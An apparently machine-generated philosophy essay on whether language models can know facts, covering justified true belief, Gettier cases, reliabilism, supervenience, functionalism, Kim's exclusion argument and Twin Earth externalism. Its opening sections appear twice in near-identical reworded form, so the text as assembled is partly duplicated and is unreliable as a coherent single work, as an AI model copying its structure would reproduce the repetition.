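# How Mental States Depend on Physical and Sensorimotor Processes, and What It Would Take for a Machine to Know

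## What is being asked when we ask whether a machine knows

Epistemology is the part of philosophy that studies what knowledge is, how people get it, and how it differs from opinion and lucky guessing. The philosophy of mind studies how thoughts and feelings depend on brains, bodies and the rest of the physical world. Whether a machine can know anything is a question for both. It has also become an everyday question, because many people now ask language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for answers and have to decide how far to trust them.

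Suppose someone asks a language model where the Koraku-en garden is, and it correctly answers that the garden is in Okayama, a city in western Japan. The garden lies behind Okayama Castle, according to *Introduction to Okayama Korakuen Garden*, a text from Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism (MLIT). Does the model know where the garden is?

In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson argue that large language models (LLMs) have no knowledge. They were replying to Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul, who credit such models with at least "instrumental" knowledge, roughly the kind involved in using a tool reliably for a set task. The dispute is partly about machines and partly about the word "know", and the two issues are easy to confuse.

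The question about the word is what "know" requires, such as whether the model must believe that the garden is in Okayama, have reasons, or be aware of anything at all. The question about the machine is which lower-level facts would make it true that the model knows. These could be facts about the numbers stored inside it, the text it learned from, or perhaps the garden itself. Philosophers say that what a system knows "supervenes" on lower-level facts if there can be no difference in what it knows without some difference in those facts. An engineer with a complete print-out of the model's insides might still be unable to say whether it knows, for lack of a definition, and even a perfect definition would not settle the matter without an examination of the facts.

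Banknotes are a simpler example. A genuine note is one that the central bank issued. By that definition, the paper and ink may not settle whether a note is genuine, since a good enough forgery would match them, so an inspector has to find out where the note came from. People don't all accept one definition of knowledge, so they also disagree about what to examine when deciding whether a machine knows something.

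When people ask whether a machine knows something, they want to know whether the word "know", as they already use it, applies to the machine. Stipulating a technical sense of the word for machines would answer a different question. Hannon, in *Knowledge, Concept of*, points out that "know" is among the ten most commonly used verbs in English, and that linguists list it among the very few words with an equivalent in every human language (he adds "allegedly").

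### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is an artificial neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. In the first stage of training, pretraining, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's predictions on a huge body of text and code. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the usual design, the transformer. Each layer of a transformer updates the numbers that represent a token by mixing in information from the other tokens in proportion to their relevance. This lets the network link "it" to "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy". After pretraining, the model continues text well but follows instructions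 badly. In the second stage, posttraining, developers train it further on sample conversations and on replies that people have ranked, so that it answers questions. The model generates an answer one token at a time, adding each to the text before computing the next.

The model outputs "Okayama" because training on billions of sentences, some of them about the garden, adjusted its weights until that word became a probable continuation. Nobody entered the garden's location in a table for the model to look up. This history does not show that the model lacks knowledge, because a network's training objective does not fully describe what the trained network does, just as natural selection for reproduction does not mean that reproducing is all an animal does. Some people infer from the training that the model doesn't know, an inference Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Rejecting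 that inference gives no positive reason to think that the model knows anything.

### Knowing that and knowing how

*The Analysis of Knowledge*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the examples of Susan knowing that Alyssa is a musician, knowing how to ride a bicycle, and knowing Alyssa. Knowing that Alyssa is a musician is knowing that something is the case, which philosophers call knowing-that, or propositional knowledge. Knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing how to do something. Knowing Alyssa is acquaintance, which matters less for machines.

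The terms knowing-that and knowing-how go back to Gilbert Ryle in 1949, and philosophers still argue about how the two are related. Jason Stanley, for example, holds that knowing how to do something is knowing facts about how to do it. A model's ability to answer geography questions looks at first like knowing-how, but the question about Koraku-en is about knowing-that. How someone interprets the model's performance will therefore depend on whether they think enough skill of the right kind amounts to knowing facts.

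### Justified true belief and the Gettier problem

Twentieth-century epistemologists spent much of their effort trying to complete the sentence "S knows that p if and only if ...", where S is a person and p is a statement. The best-known attempt has three conditions:

1. p is true;
2. S believes that p;
3. S is justified in believing that p.

The first is the least controversial. Nobody knows that Hillary Clinton won the 2016 US presidential election, because she lost. Philosophers call knowing *factive* because, unlike a belief, what someone knows must be true. People sometimes say that they "knew" she would win, and a few philosophers take this literally, but most treat it as exaggeration.

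The belief condition is more troublesome. It requires full belief, something like being sure, so a hunch that p is probably true does not count. Colin Radford's 1966 example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, casts doubt on whether knowledge requires such belief. It involves a man who can be compared with a chatbot.

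## What is being asked when we ask whether a machine knows

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is, how people get it, and how it differs from opinion and lucky guessing. The philosophy of mind studies how thoughts and feelings depend on brains, bodies and the rest of the physical world. Whether a machine can know anything is a question for both. It has also become an everyday question, because many people now ask questions of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and have to decide how far to trust the replies.

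Suppose someone asks a language model where the Koraku-en garden is, and it correctly answers that the garden is in Okayama, a city in western Japan. According to *Introduction to Okayama Korakuen Garden*, a text from Japan's ministry of land, infrastructure, transport and tourism, the garden lies behind Okayama Castle. Does the model know where the garden is?

In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson argue that large language models (LLMs) have no knowledge. They were replying to Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul, who credit these models with at least "instrumental" knowledge, roughly the kind that consists in using a tool reliably for a set task. The dispute is partly about machines and partly about the word "know", and the two issues are easy to confuse.

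The question about the word is what "know" requires, such as whether the model must believe that the garden is in Okayama, have reasons, or be aware of anything at all. The question about the machine is which lower-level facts would make it true that the model knows. These could be facts about the numbers stored inside it, the text it learned from, and perhaps the garden itself. Philosophers say that what a system knows supervenes on lower-level facts if there can be no difference in what it knows without some difference in those facts. To tell whether the model knows, we need both a definition of knowing and the relevant facts about the model. An engineer with a complete print-out of the model's insides could still be unable to tell without the definition.

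Banknotes are a simpler example. A genuine note is one that the central bank issued, and anyone who accepts that definition can see that the paper and ink may not show whether a note is genuine, since a good enough forgery would match them. The inspector has to find out where the note came from. People don't agree on a definition of knowledge, so they also disagree about what to examine to decide whether a machine knows something.

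People who ask whether a machine knows something already have a use for the word "know", and they want to find out whether it applies to the machine. Hannon points out in *Knowledge, Concept of* that "know" is among the ten most commonly used verbs in English, and that linguists count it among the very few words with an equivalent in every human language, though he qualifies the second claim with "allegedly". Giving "know" a special technical sense for machines would answer a different question.

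### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is an artificial neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. The network works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. In pretraining, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's predictions on a huge body of text and code. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the usual design, the transformer. Each layer of a transformer updates the numbers that represent a token by mixing in information from other tokens, in proportion to their relevance. This lets the network link "it" to "class" in a sentence about a student who chose a class because it was easy. After pretraining, the network continues text well but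 is bad at following instructions. Developers then train it to answer questions, using sample conversations and replies that people have ranked, in a stage called posttraining. The model writes an answer one token at a time, adding each to the text before computing the next.

Training on sentences about the garden, along with a vast number of other sentences, adjusted the model's weights until "Okayama" became a probable continuation. Nobody entered the garden's location in a table for the model to look up. A network's training objective does not completely describe what the trained network does, so Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference, which some people make, that the model doesn't know where the garden is because all it does is predict tokens. Rejecting this bad argument gives no positive reason to think that the model knows anything.

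### Knowing that and knowing how

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* gives the examples of Susan knowing that Alyssa is a musician, knowing how to ride a bicycle, and knowing Alyssa. The first is knowing-that, or propositional knowledge, which means knowing that something is the case. The second is knowing-how, which means knowing how to do something. The third is acquaintance, which matters less for machines.

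Gilbert Ryle made the contrast between knowing-that and knowing-how famous in 1949, and philosophers still argue about how they are related. Jason Stanley, for example, holds that knowing how to do something consists in knowing facts about how to do it. A model's skill at answering geography questions looks at first like knowing-how, while the question about Koraku-en concerns knowing-that. How someone interprets the model's performance will therefore depend on whether they think enough skill of the right kind amounts to knowing facts.

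### Justified true belief and the Gettier problem

Epistemologists in the twentieth century put a great deal of work into completing the sentence "S knows that p if and only if ...", where S is a person and p is a statement. The best-known attempt has three conditions:

1. p is true;
2. S believes that p;
3. S is justified in believing that p.

Truth is the least controversial of these. Nobody knows that Hillary Clinton won the 2016 US presidential election, because she did not win it. Philosophers call knowing *factive* because one can only know what is true, though one can believe what is false. People sometimes say they "knew" she would win, but most epistemologists treat that as exaggeration.

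The belief condition is more controversial. It requires full belief, something close to being sure, and philosophers disagree about whether knowledge needs it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example that Colin Radford published in 1966. Albert takes a quiz on English history, thinks he is guessing, and correctly answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603. He also gets most of the other questions right, so he evidently learned these facts once and still remembers them. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date without believing it, and there is some evidence that many ordinary speakers agree. Others reply that Albert has a tacit belief, or that he does not know the date after all. The example is relevant to machines because a machine might also give right answers reliably while it remains doubtful whether it believes anything.

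The justification condition rules out beliefs that are true only by luck. If William flips a coin and feels certain, for no reason, that it will land tails, he doesn't know that it will, even if it does. A language model could be in much the same position. A model that answered "Okayama" whenever it was asked where any Japanese garden is would be right about Koraku-en, but only by luck.

The three conditions together are not enough for knowledge, as Gettier argued in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963). He assumes that a person can be justified in believing something false. He also assumes that if a person is justified in believing P, correctly deduces Q from P, and accepts Q because of that deduction, then the person is justified in believing Q.

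Suppose Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted the coins in Jones's pocket and found ten. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get the job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. From this he deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket, though he has not counted them. The sentence he deduced is true, he believes it, and by the assumption about deduction he is justified in believing it. Yet he does not know it, because the coins in his own pocket make it true and all his evidence is about Jones.

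Examples of this kind are much older than Gettier. Around 770 the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described people who hurry toward a mirage and, by luck, find water under a rock there. But Gettier started the long search for a repair, and none has won general acceptance. An obvious one is to add that the belief must not rest on any false step, which rules out Smith's belief because he reasoned from the falsehood that Jones would get the job. It arguably doesn't rule out the belief of James, who sees what looks like a dog in a field and believes there is a dog there. He is looking at a robot that looks exactly like a dog, but a real dog is hidden a few feet away. His belief is true and comes straight from seeing, arguably with no false step, yet it still seems too lucky to be knowledge.

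### Reliabilism and other accounts

Philosophers disagree about what justifies a belief. Internalists think justification depends wholly on something inside the believer, such as the evidence the believer has in mind. Externalists think facts outside the believer can matter too. According to reliabilism, an externalist view, a belief is justified, or counts as knowledge if true, because a reliable process produced it, meaning one that tends to yield a high proportion of true beliefs. A child with good eyesight can know that there is a cup on the table without being able to give any reason to trust eyesight.

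This view appeals to anyone interested in machines because it seems to replace a hard question about reasons with a count of right and wrong answers, but the result depends on which cases are counted. A model might be excellent on famous gardens and poor on village shrines, and the process that produced the answer about Koraku-en can be described as either "answering questions about famous gardens" or "answering questions about places in Japan". Epistemologists call this the generality problem, and it arises for people too. In Alvin Goldman's 1976 example, Henry drives through a county full of barn fronts that look exactly like barns from the road, and happens to look at the one real barn. His eyesight is reliable in general but cannot tell barns from fronts on that road, and most philosophers say he does not know that he is looking at a barn.

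Some philosophers do not accept the three conditions as a definition of knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) collects five definitions and works out what each would require of a language model. Crispin Sartwell drops justification and defines knowledge as true belief, but he holds that a belief exists only within a system of related beliefs, so a bare guess does not count. Fierro and colleagues turn this into a requirement that the model also believe everything that follows from a statement it knows and nothing that contradicts it. No human meets this requirement. For Linda Zagzebski, knowledge is belief that comes from acts of intellectual virtue, in which the believer aims at the truth and reaches it because of that aim. Timothy Williamson denies that knowledge can be broken down into simpler parts, and explains belief in terms of knowledge instead.

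There may also be a weaker everyday sense of "know". A teacher who wants to find out how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria would naturally count those who say "Vienna", without asking how they came to think so. Much research on language models uses "know" about this loosely. In 2019, Petroni and colleagues counted a model as knowing a fact if it correctly filled the blank in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is ...". Fierro and colleagues note a difficulty with this, which is that a model may fill that blank with Berlin and a reworded version of it with Hamburg. A teacher would hesitate to count a student who did that as knowing the capital.

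### Consciousness, access and the candidates

None of these definitions mentions feeling or awareness, though some may have been written with a conscious person in mind. The philosopher Ned Block is usually cited for distinguishing two notions of consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like for the subject to be in it, as there is with a toothache. Access is the availability of a state's content for reasoning, report and the control of action, whether or not the subject feels anything. In people the two mostly go together, so a patient who feels a toothache can also tell the dentist which tooth it is. For the model, access would mean that it can use the garden's location when someone words the question differently or asks which city to book a hotel in. Experimenters can test for that, but they have no comparable test for whether there is anything it is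 like to be the model.

In this debate, a non-conscious entity is therefore one that people assume has no experience, and nobody has proved that language models have none. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current models are unlikely to be conscious. Some hold that consciousness depends on the fine-grained workings of living bodies. Others think a machine could be conscious but that transformers lack features that leading theories require, such as feedback loops that maintain internal states. But in a survey that Colombatto and Fleming published in 2024, 67% of US adults attributed some degree of phenomenal consciousness to ChatGPT. We can ask whether a thing could know anything if it had no experience without first settling whether language models are conscious.

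People have asked this about very different things. A thermostat responds to the temperature and does little else. A worm has a nervous system and can learn, but nobody knows whether it feels. A company's files and staff may together contain a fact that no single employee could state. Language models can state many facts, so they are the hardest of the four to dismiss and perhaps also the easiest to overrate.

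Four cases help test a definition of knowledge. A thermostat switches the heating on when the room gets too cold. A missile tracks an aircraft, turning when the aircraft turns. A go-kart plans its turns before it reaches them. A ship's crew draws an accurate chart of a coast, but the ship sinks with the chart on board.

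## Supervenience, and what it does and does not explain

An exact copy of the sunken ship's chart would show the same bays and headlands as the original, because two charts cannot show different shapes unless their ink differs somewhere. The shapes supervene on the ink, but the copy's accuracy also depends on the coast. Most philosophers think mental states depend on the physical world in much this way. For about thirty years their favourite word for this dependence was "supervenience", though it explains less than many of them hoped.

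### From ethics to the philosophy of mind

The idea of supervenience came from ethics. In 1922 the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore wrote that if a thing has a certain intrinsic value, anything exactly like it must have the same value. R. M. Hare applied the word "supervenience" to the idea in 1952. He argued that it makes no sense to call St Francis a good man while allowing that someone else might have behaved exactly as he did, in exactly the same circumstances, and not have been good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005), Hare recalled hearing the word used this way in Oxford in the 1940s, but not who used it.

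Donald Davidson brought the word "supervenience" into the philosophy of mind in "Mental Events" (1970). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* explains that he wanted to keep three principles that look inconsistent. The first is that mental events interact causally with physical ones, as when a wish to stay dry makes a man open his umbrella. The second is that wherever one event causes another, a strict law covers the pair. The third is that no strict laws connect the mental with the physical. To reconcile them, he argued that every mental event is also a physical event. A strict law covers the man's wish under its physical description, perhaps as a pattern of firing neurons, and the law need not mention wishes. He called this view anomalous monism, and added that mental characteristics supervene on physical ones.

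*Supervenience and the Explanatory Primacy of the Physical*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that he never argued for that addition and offers some reasons on his behalf. Someone who knows a man's reasons can predict that he will open his umbrella, and someone using physics could in principle predict the same movement of his arm. Such predictions agree countless times a day, which would seem miraculous if the physical facts put no constraint on the mental ones. This is a good reason to expect some connection between them, though supervenience is not the only connection that could explain the agreement.

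Davidson had left it open what exactly the connection was. Jaegwon Kim spent much of the 1980s distinguishing the things he might have meant.

### Weak, strong and global supervenience

Kim's definitions use possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could be, and the actual world is one of them. A is the set of properties that supervene, and B is the set they supervene on. A(x, w) is the full list of A-properties that a thing x has in a world w, and B(x, w) is the full list of its B-properties there.

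Weak supervenience compares things within a single world:

∀w ∀x, y in w: B(x, w) = B(y, w) → A(x, w) = A(y, w)

In words, no possible world contains two things that match in their B-properties and differ in their A-properties. Strong supervenience also compares things across worlds:

∀w₁, w₂ ∀x in w₁ ∀y in w₂: B(x, w₁) = B(y, w₂) → A(x, w₁) = A(y, w₂)

Under strong supervenience, no two things can match in B and differ in A, even if they are in different possible worlds. Strong supervenience entails weak supervenience because it also covers things in the same world.

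The Koraku-en garden provides a case where weak supervenience holds and strong supervenience fails. Let A contain one property, having asserted something true, and let B contain only properties of the form "having asserted that p". Mika and Ken have each made one assertion in their lives, that Koraku-en is in Okayama, and they make it in both of these worlds:

| World | Where the garden is | What each of them asserts | Has Mika asserted a truth? | Has Ken? |
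|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | Okayama | Koraku-en is in Okayama | Yes | Yes |
| w₂ | Hiroshima | Koraku-en is in Okayama | No | No |

Within each world, Mika and Ken match in both B and A. In any world, if two people have asserted exactly the same things, either both have asserted a truth or neither has, because a proposition cannot be both true and false in the same world. Weak supervenience therefore holds. But Mika has asserted the same things in w₁ and w₂, and she has asserted a truth only in w₁, so strong supervenience fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a case of this form.

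Strong supervenience fails here because B leaves out the garden. It would hold again if B also included the facts that make people's assertions true or false. Mark Moyer has argued that weak and strong supervenience coincide when A and B contain only intrinsic properties, the ones a thing has regardless of its surroundings. If two things from different worlds match in B but differ in A, strong supervenience fails. Moyer assumes that some further world contains intrinsic copies of both things, so weak supervenience fails too.

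Kim argued that Davidson could not appeal to strong supervenience, because it would commit him to the strict psychophysical laws he denied. Davidson replied that he had meant only weak supervenience. This is a very weak claim, since, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* points out, it is consistent with a world physically identical to ours that has no conscious beings. Davidson would also need to explain why physical twins must match mentally within a world if they need not match across worlds. The match in the garden case is easy to explain, because Mika and Ken share a garden, but it is hard to see what would explain it for minds in general.

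Global supervenience compares whole worlds. If two worlds have the same pattern of B-properties spread over their inhabitants, they must have the same pattern of A-properties. To make "same pattern" exact, let f be any one-to-one matching of everything in w₁ with everything in w₂:

∀w₁, w₂ ∀f: [∀x B(x, w₁) = B(f(x), w₂)] → [∀x A(x, w₁) = A(f(x), w₂)]

In the strict version of supervenience, any matching that pairs each thing with a B-twin must also pair it with an A-twin. A looser version requires only that if some matching preserves the B-properties, then some matching, perhaps a different one, preserves the A-properties. Physicalists need the strict version because the looser one would allow a world physically just like ours in which Taylor Swift and Peter Singer have exchanged mental lives.

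Global supervenience suits properties that depend on more than the thing that has them, such as being a genuine banknote. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that some mental states may also be like this. If what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, the thought's supervenience base extends beyond the brain. On some theories of perception, the supervenience base of seeing includes the moving body.

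All these definitions also depend on which worlds count as possible. In metals, electrical and thermal conductivity vary together because of the Wiedemann-Franz law, a law of nature, so each supervenes on the other in every world with our laws. The surface area of a perfect sphere supervenes on its volume in every world, whatever its laws.

### What the pattern leaves open

Nearly everyone, including most dualists, accepts that the mental supervenes on the physical in some sense. Suppose that pain in humans always occurs with a certain brain state. An identity theorist says that pain is that brain state, so one never varies without the other. A functionalist says that the brain state plays the role that defines pain. An emergentist such as C. D. Broad, writing in the 1920s, says that pain is a new and fundamental property that complex organisms have whenever their parts are arranged in the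 right way. A dualist such as David Chalmers says that the feeling of pain is not physical, and that basic laws of nature connect it to the brain.

Some of these people disagree about how strong the "cannot" is. Chalmers thinks that there could have been a "zombie", a creature physically identical to a conscious person but without experience, though our laws rule it out. So he accepts supervenience across the worlds with our laws and denies it across all possible worlds. Physicalists want it across a wider range than he accepts. But strengthening the "cannot" does not separate the identity theorist from the functionalist, and it does not guarantee that the A-properties depend on the B-properties. For example, the fact that 2 + 2 = 4 supervenes on the colour of somebody's T-shirt, because arithmetic is the same in every possible world. The area of a circle supervenes on its radius and the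 radius on the area, though they can hardly each depend on the other.

Terence Horgan argued in 1993 that physicalists must explain supervenience itself, without appealing to anything a physicalist would reject. William Lycan calls explained supervenience "superdupervenience". Moore held that goodness was not a natural property, but that it could not vary without some variation in a thing's other features. If minds were related to brains in the way Moore thought goodness was related to natural facts, the mental would supervene on the physical, but this would do little to support physicalism. Stephen Schiffer complained that calling Moore's relation "supervenience" just added mystery to mystery. *Physicalism and Moorean Supervenience* defends the more tolerant view that supervenience of Moore's kind is not in itself incompatible with physicalism.

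One can resist Horgan's demand by saying that explanation has to stop somewhere. Zangwill (1997), in *Explaining Supervenience*, holds that some supervenience relations are brute, meaning that nothing further explains them. He may be right about some, but a physicalist who says this about pain and the brain loses an advantage over Chalmers, whose basic laws are also brute.

Many philosophers now prefer to talk about grounding or realisation. One fact grounds another when the second holds in virtue of the first. Grounding excludes trivial cases of supervenience, since facts about a T-shirt do not ground the fact that 2 + 2 = 4, and it normally runs in one direction only. Philosophers dispute whether it makes progress, because the claim that brain facts ground pain implies that there is an explanation but does not give one. Realisation is more specific. On the most common account, a physical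 property realises a mental property when it plays the causal role that defines the mental property.

Kovacs argues in *The myth of the myth of supervenience* that philosophers have been too quick to call supervenience unexplanatory. One objection is that supervenience can run in both directions, but this is easily fixed by counting only the cases where A supervenes on B and B does not supervene on A. Kovacs admits that this restriction doesn't make the relation explanatory, because "having smaller mass than" also runs in one direction and explains little. But he claims that nobody has found an interesting test that supervenience fails and the accepted explanatory relations pass. Even if he is right, learning that pain supervenes on the brain doesn't tell us what makes a brain state a pain, and this is what we want to know in the case of machines.

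### Functionalism and multiple realisability

Functionalism does offer an answer. It defines a mental state by what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other mental states, whereas behaviourism tries to define mental states by behaviour alone. On a crude version of functionalism, pain is the state that bodily damage causes and that in turn causes distress, a wish for it to stop, and attempts to protect the damaged part. If a brain state has those causes and effects, it realises pain.

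This would explain why pain supervenes on the physical. The physical facts and laws settle what causes what in the brain, and therefore whether some state there plays the pain role. On this definition, being in pain is just having a state that plays that role, so a physical duplicate under the same laws would also be in pain. Endicott reports that many philosophers use functional roles to explain supervenience like this, though he rejects a central part of the explanation himself. The explanation also depends on the definition being right. Someone who thinks that a state could play the whole role and not hurt will say that functionalism has explained the supervenience of something other than pain.

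Different physical states can play the same role, which philosophers call multiple realisability. Being a good timekeeper supervenes on how a watch is built, since two watches built exactly alike keep time equally well. But one good watch may run on a spring and another on a quartz crystal. Likewise, an octopus might have a state that plays the pain role even though its nervous system is very different from ours, and so might a machine made of silicon. Functionalism is the main reason philosophers think a machine could share a mental state with an animal.

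Hilary Putnam used an example to argue that the shared, higher-level property can also give the better explanation. A square peg 5 inches on each side will not go through a round hole 5 inches across in a board, because the peg is about 7.1 inches from corner to corner. Putnam thought that listing the position and momentum of every atom in the peg and the board would not explain this, because almost all of those details could have been different and the peg still would not have fit. Jerry Fodor argued in 1974 that the properties studied by sciences like psychology are generally like the peg's size and shape. He thought physics could not replace those sciences because too many different physical arrangements can realise these properties.

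Whether a machine has the state depends on how finely one describes the role. Analytical functionalists take the role from everyday beliefs about pain, while psychofunctionalists take it from scientific psychology. A role that includes the details of human attention and memory may exclude the octopus as well as the machine. Knowledge raises a further difficulty because it is factive. A state can play the same role inside Mika's head in w₁ and w₂, but it can be knowledge of where the garden is only in w₁.

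### Kim's exclusion argument

Functionalists usually conclude from multiple realisability that a mental property is not identical to any physical one. Many philosophers combine this with supervenience and call themselves non-reductive physicalists. Francescotti (1998) describes their position as dominant in the philosophy of mind and lists Kim's exclusion argument among the challenges to it. Kim concludes that on this view mental properties cause nothing.

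Suppose Ana wants tea and reaches for the kettle. Call her wanting tea M, and call the neural state on which it supervenes P. We would ordinarily say that she reached because she wanted tea. Kim's argument has three premises:

1. Distinctness. M is not identical to P or to any other physical property.
2. Causal closure of the physical. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
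3. No systematic overdetermination. The effects of mental states do not regularly have two separate sufficient causes, as a death does when two bullets reach the heart together.

Ana's reaching is a physical event, so by closure it has a sufficient physical cause, and P is the obvious candidate. Suppose that M also caused the reaching. By distinctness, M is not P, so the reaching had two causes. The same would be true of everything anyone has ever done because they wanted to, which is the systematic overdetermination that the last premise rules out. Closure requires the physical cause, so we must conclude that M did not cause Ana to reach for the kettle. By the same reasoning, no mental property ever causes a bodily movement.

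Saying that mental states at least cause other mental states does not help either. If thinking of an old love makes someone sad, the sadness supervenes on a state of the brain. The thought can cause the sadness only by causing that brain state, and then the same argument applies again.

Closure is the principle that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause. It allows physical events to have non-physical causes as well, but the ban on overdetermination rules those out. Davidson does not avoid the problem by identifying each mental event with a physical one. In his view, wanting tea causes the reaching, since it is a physical event. But this leaves open whether it does so because it is a case of wanting tea or only because of its physical properties.

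If the argument works, it applies to knowledge. When a woman who knows where Koraku-en is boards the train to Okayama, her knowledge would play no part in causing her to board. Most philosophers find this so hard to believe that they have looked for a premise to reject.

### Two replies

Reductionists deny that mental properties are distinct from physical ones. If wanting tea just is a physical property, the reaching has one cause that we can describe in two ways, rather than two competing causes. David Lewis compared the mind to a picture made of a million light and dark spots. The picture is real and has interesting features, but these are just a matter of how the spots are arranged, and an inventory of the spots would be complete without mentioning the picture.

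Reductionists then need to say which physical property pain is, given that so many different ones could realise it. Kim proposed a way to construct one. If the base contains just two properties, F and G, everything falls into one of four boxes: F and G, F without G, G without F, or neither. If pain strongly supervenes on F and G, the things in any one box are either all in pain or all free of it. Kim connects the descriptions of the boxes whose members are in pain with "or", which gives a physical description that fits all and only the things in pain. The same method works for n base properties, which give 2ⁿ boxes, though the description may be infinitely long.

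Critics doubt that such a string of "or"s picks out a genuine property. Geoffrey Hellman and Frank Thompson refused to allow infinite combinations of this sort. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that restriction ad hoc and suggests questioning instead whether applying "or", "and" and "not" to properties always produces further properties. Even if the long disjunction is a genuine property, the fact that it always occurs together with pain doesn't show that the two are the same property. In *Psychophysical supervenience and nonreductive materialism*, Marras (1993) denies that supervenience makes the mental reducible to the physical, whether reduction means explanation or identity.

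Kim also considered reducing pain one species at a time, so that human pain is one physical property and octopus pain another. This preserves mental causation in both species, but they no longer share a single state of pain. Any pain a machine had would also be a separate property.

The other reply starts from a different view of causation, the interventionist account developed by James Woodward. On this account, X causes Y if there is a possible intervention on X that would change Y. An intervention is roughly an experimenter's manipulation that sets X to a new value and affects Y, if at all, only through X. If someone changes Ana's mind so that she no longer wants tea, she doesn't reach for the kettle. If someone instead changes P to a slightly different neural state that also realises wanting tea, she still reaches for it. So whether she reaches depends on whether she wants tea, and much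 less on which neural state realises the wanting. On this account, M is a cause of the reaching, in many ways a better candidate than P, and the existence of a sufficient physical cause does not exclude it.

Michael Baumgartner pointed out that supervenience makes it hard to tell whether the change in Ana's arm came about through M or directly through P. Ordinarily we would hold P fixed and vary M, but M supervenes on P, so nobody can change what Ana wants without changing her brain as well. Woodward replies that it is a mistake to ask for such an experiment. An experimenter testing M should hold fixed the other factors that could vary independently of M, and P, as M's supervenience base, is not one of those. A chemist who tests whether temperature affects a reaction doesn't have to hold the motion of the molecules fixed while heating the flask.

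The interventionist account seems right about how scientists find causes, and it fits how everyone talks about wants and beliefs. It will not satisfy someone who thinks that a cause must produce its effect, for example by transferring energy, and who wants to know whether M itself produces anything. To that person, the interventionist has shown only that facts about what people want are good for predicting and controlling what they do. The reductionist can answer the question about production, but only by giving up the claim that M is distinct from its physical base. Anyone content with difference-making can keep both multiple realisability and mental causation. That combination is more attractive if one hopes to say that a machine and a person did the right thing because they both knew the same fact.

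### What supervenience implies for machines

Suppose someone made an atom-for-atom duplicate of the woman on the train, in this world. If what she knows supervenes on her present physical state alone, the duplicate also knows that Koraku-en is in Okayama. If it supervenes partly on her surroundings or her past, the duplicate is guaranteed to know this only if it matches her in those respects too.

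Language models are not duplicates of anyone. They differ from people in what they are made of, how they work and how they came to be, and supervenience leaves open whether any of these differences matter. It doesn't even rule out that trivial differences matter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two men who are alike except that one has put on aftershave. Strong supervenience is consistent with only one of them being conscious, because they differ physically, so our reasons for thinking aftershave irrelevant to consciousness must come from elsewhere.

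The same is true of more realistic cases. A company may run one language model on two makes of chip, or change one of its billions of weights. Both cases involve a physical difference, so supervenience permits a difference in what the model knows. A functionalist would expect the make of chip not to matter if the model's states have the same causes and effects on both, and would want to see what the altered weight does before judging whether it matters. Both responses already require a view about which causes and effects make a state knowledge.

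## Whether knowing depends only on what is inside the knower

Nobody can know that it is raining unless it is raining, and the weather is not inside anybody's head. Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, compares a good case with a bad one. In the good case a man knows that it is raining. In the bad case he is in exactly the same internal state, so he still believes that it is raining, but it isn't. Perhaps a neighbour is hosing the window. The argument goes like this:

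1. Knowing is factive, so the man knows that it is raining only if it is.
2. His internal state, including his belief, could be the same whether or not it is raining.
3. Therefore two people could be exactly alike inside while only one of them knows that it is raining.

Philosophers call a state narrow if it depends only on what is inside the person or machine that has it, and wide if it also depends on surroundings or history. If the argument works, knowing that it is raining is wide. Knowing that one has a headache may be narrow, because an exact duplicate of that person would have the headache too.

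Knowledge depends on outside conditions besides truth. Henry's belief about the one real barn among the barn fronts was true, and he still seemed not to know. An exact duplicate of Henry, looking at the same barn in a county with no barn fronts, would know. Henry lacks knowledge because of the barn fronts further down the road, where he isn't looking.

### Twin Earth, arthritis and Swampman

Both men in the rain example believe the same thing, but in the 1970s Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge gave examples in which internal duplicates believe different things.

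Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid its people call "water" is not H2O. A man on Earth and his twin both say "water is wet", and both are right, but they are talking about different liquids, even if neither has heard of chemistry. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind* points out that Putnam meant to show that their words differ in meaning, which does not by itself entail that their thoughts differ. Burge soon argued that people's thoughts can differ in this way too, and Williamson recalls that Putnam accepted this.

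The twins cannot be exact duplicates, since a human body is largely water. Williamson's own example avoids this flaw. It describes a world where tigers never evolved but a different species looks just like them, and people exactly like us call its members "tigers". These people are right when they say "There are tigers". But their world has no tigers, so they would be wrong if they believed that there were tigers. Their belief must be about the other species.

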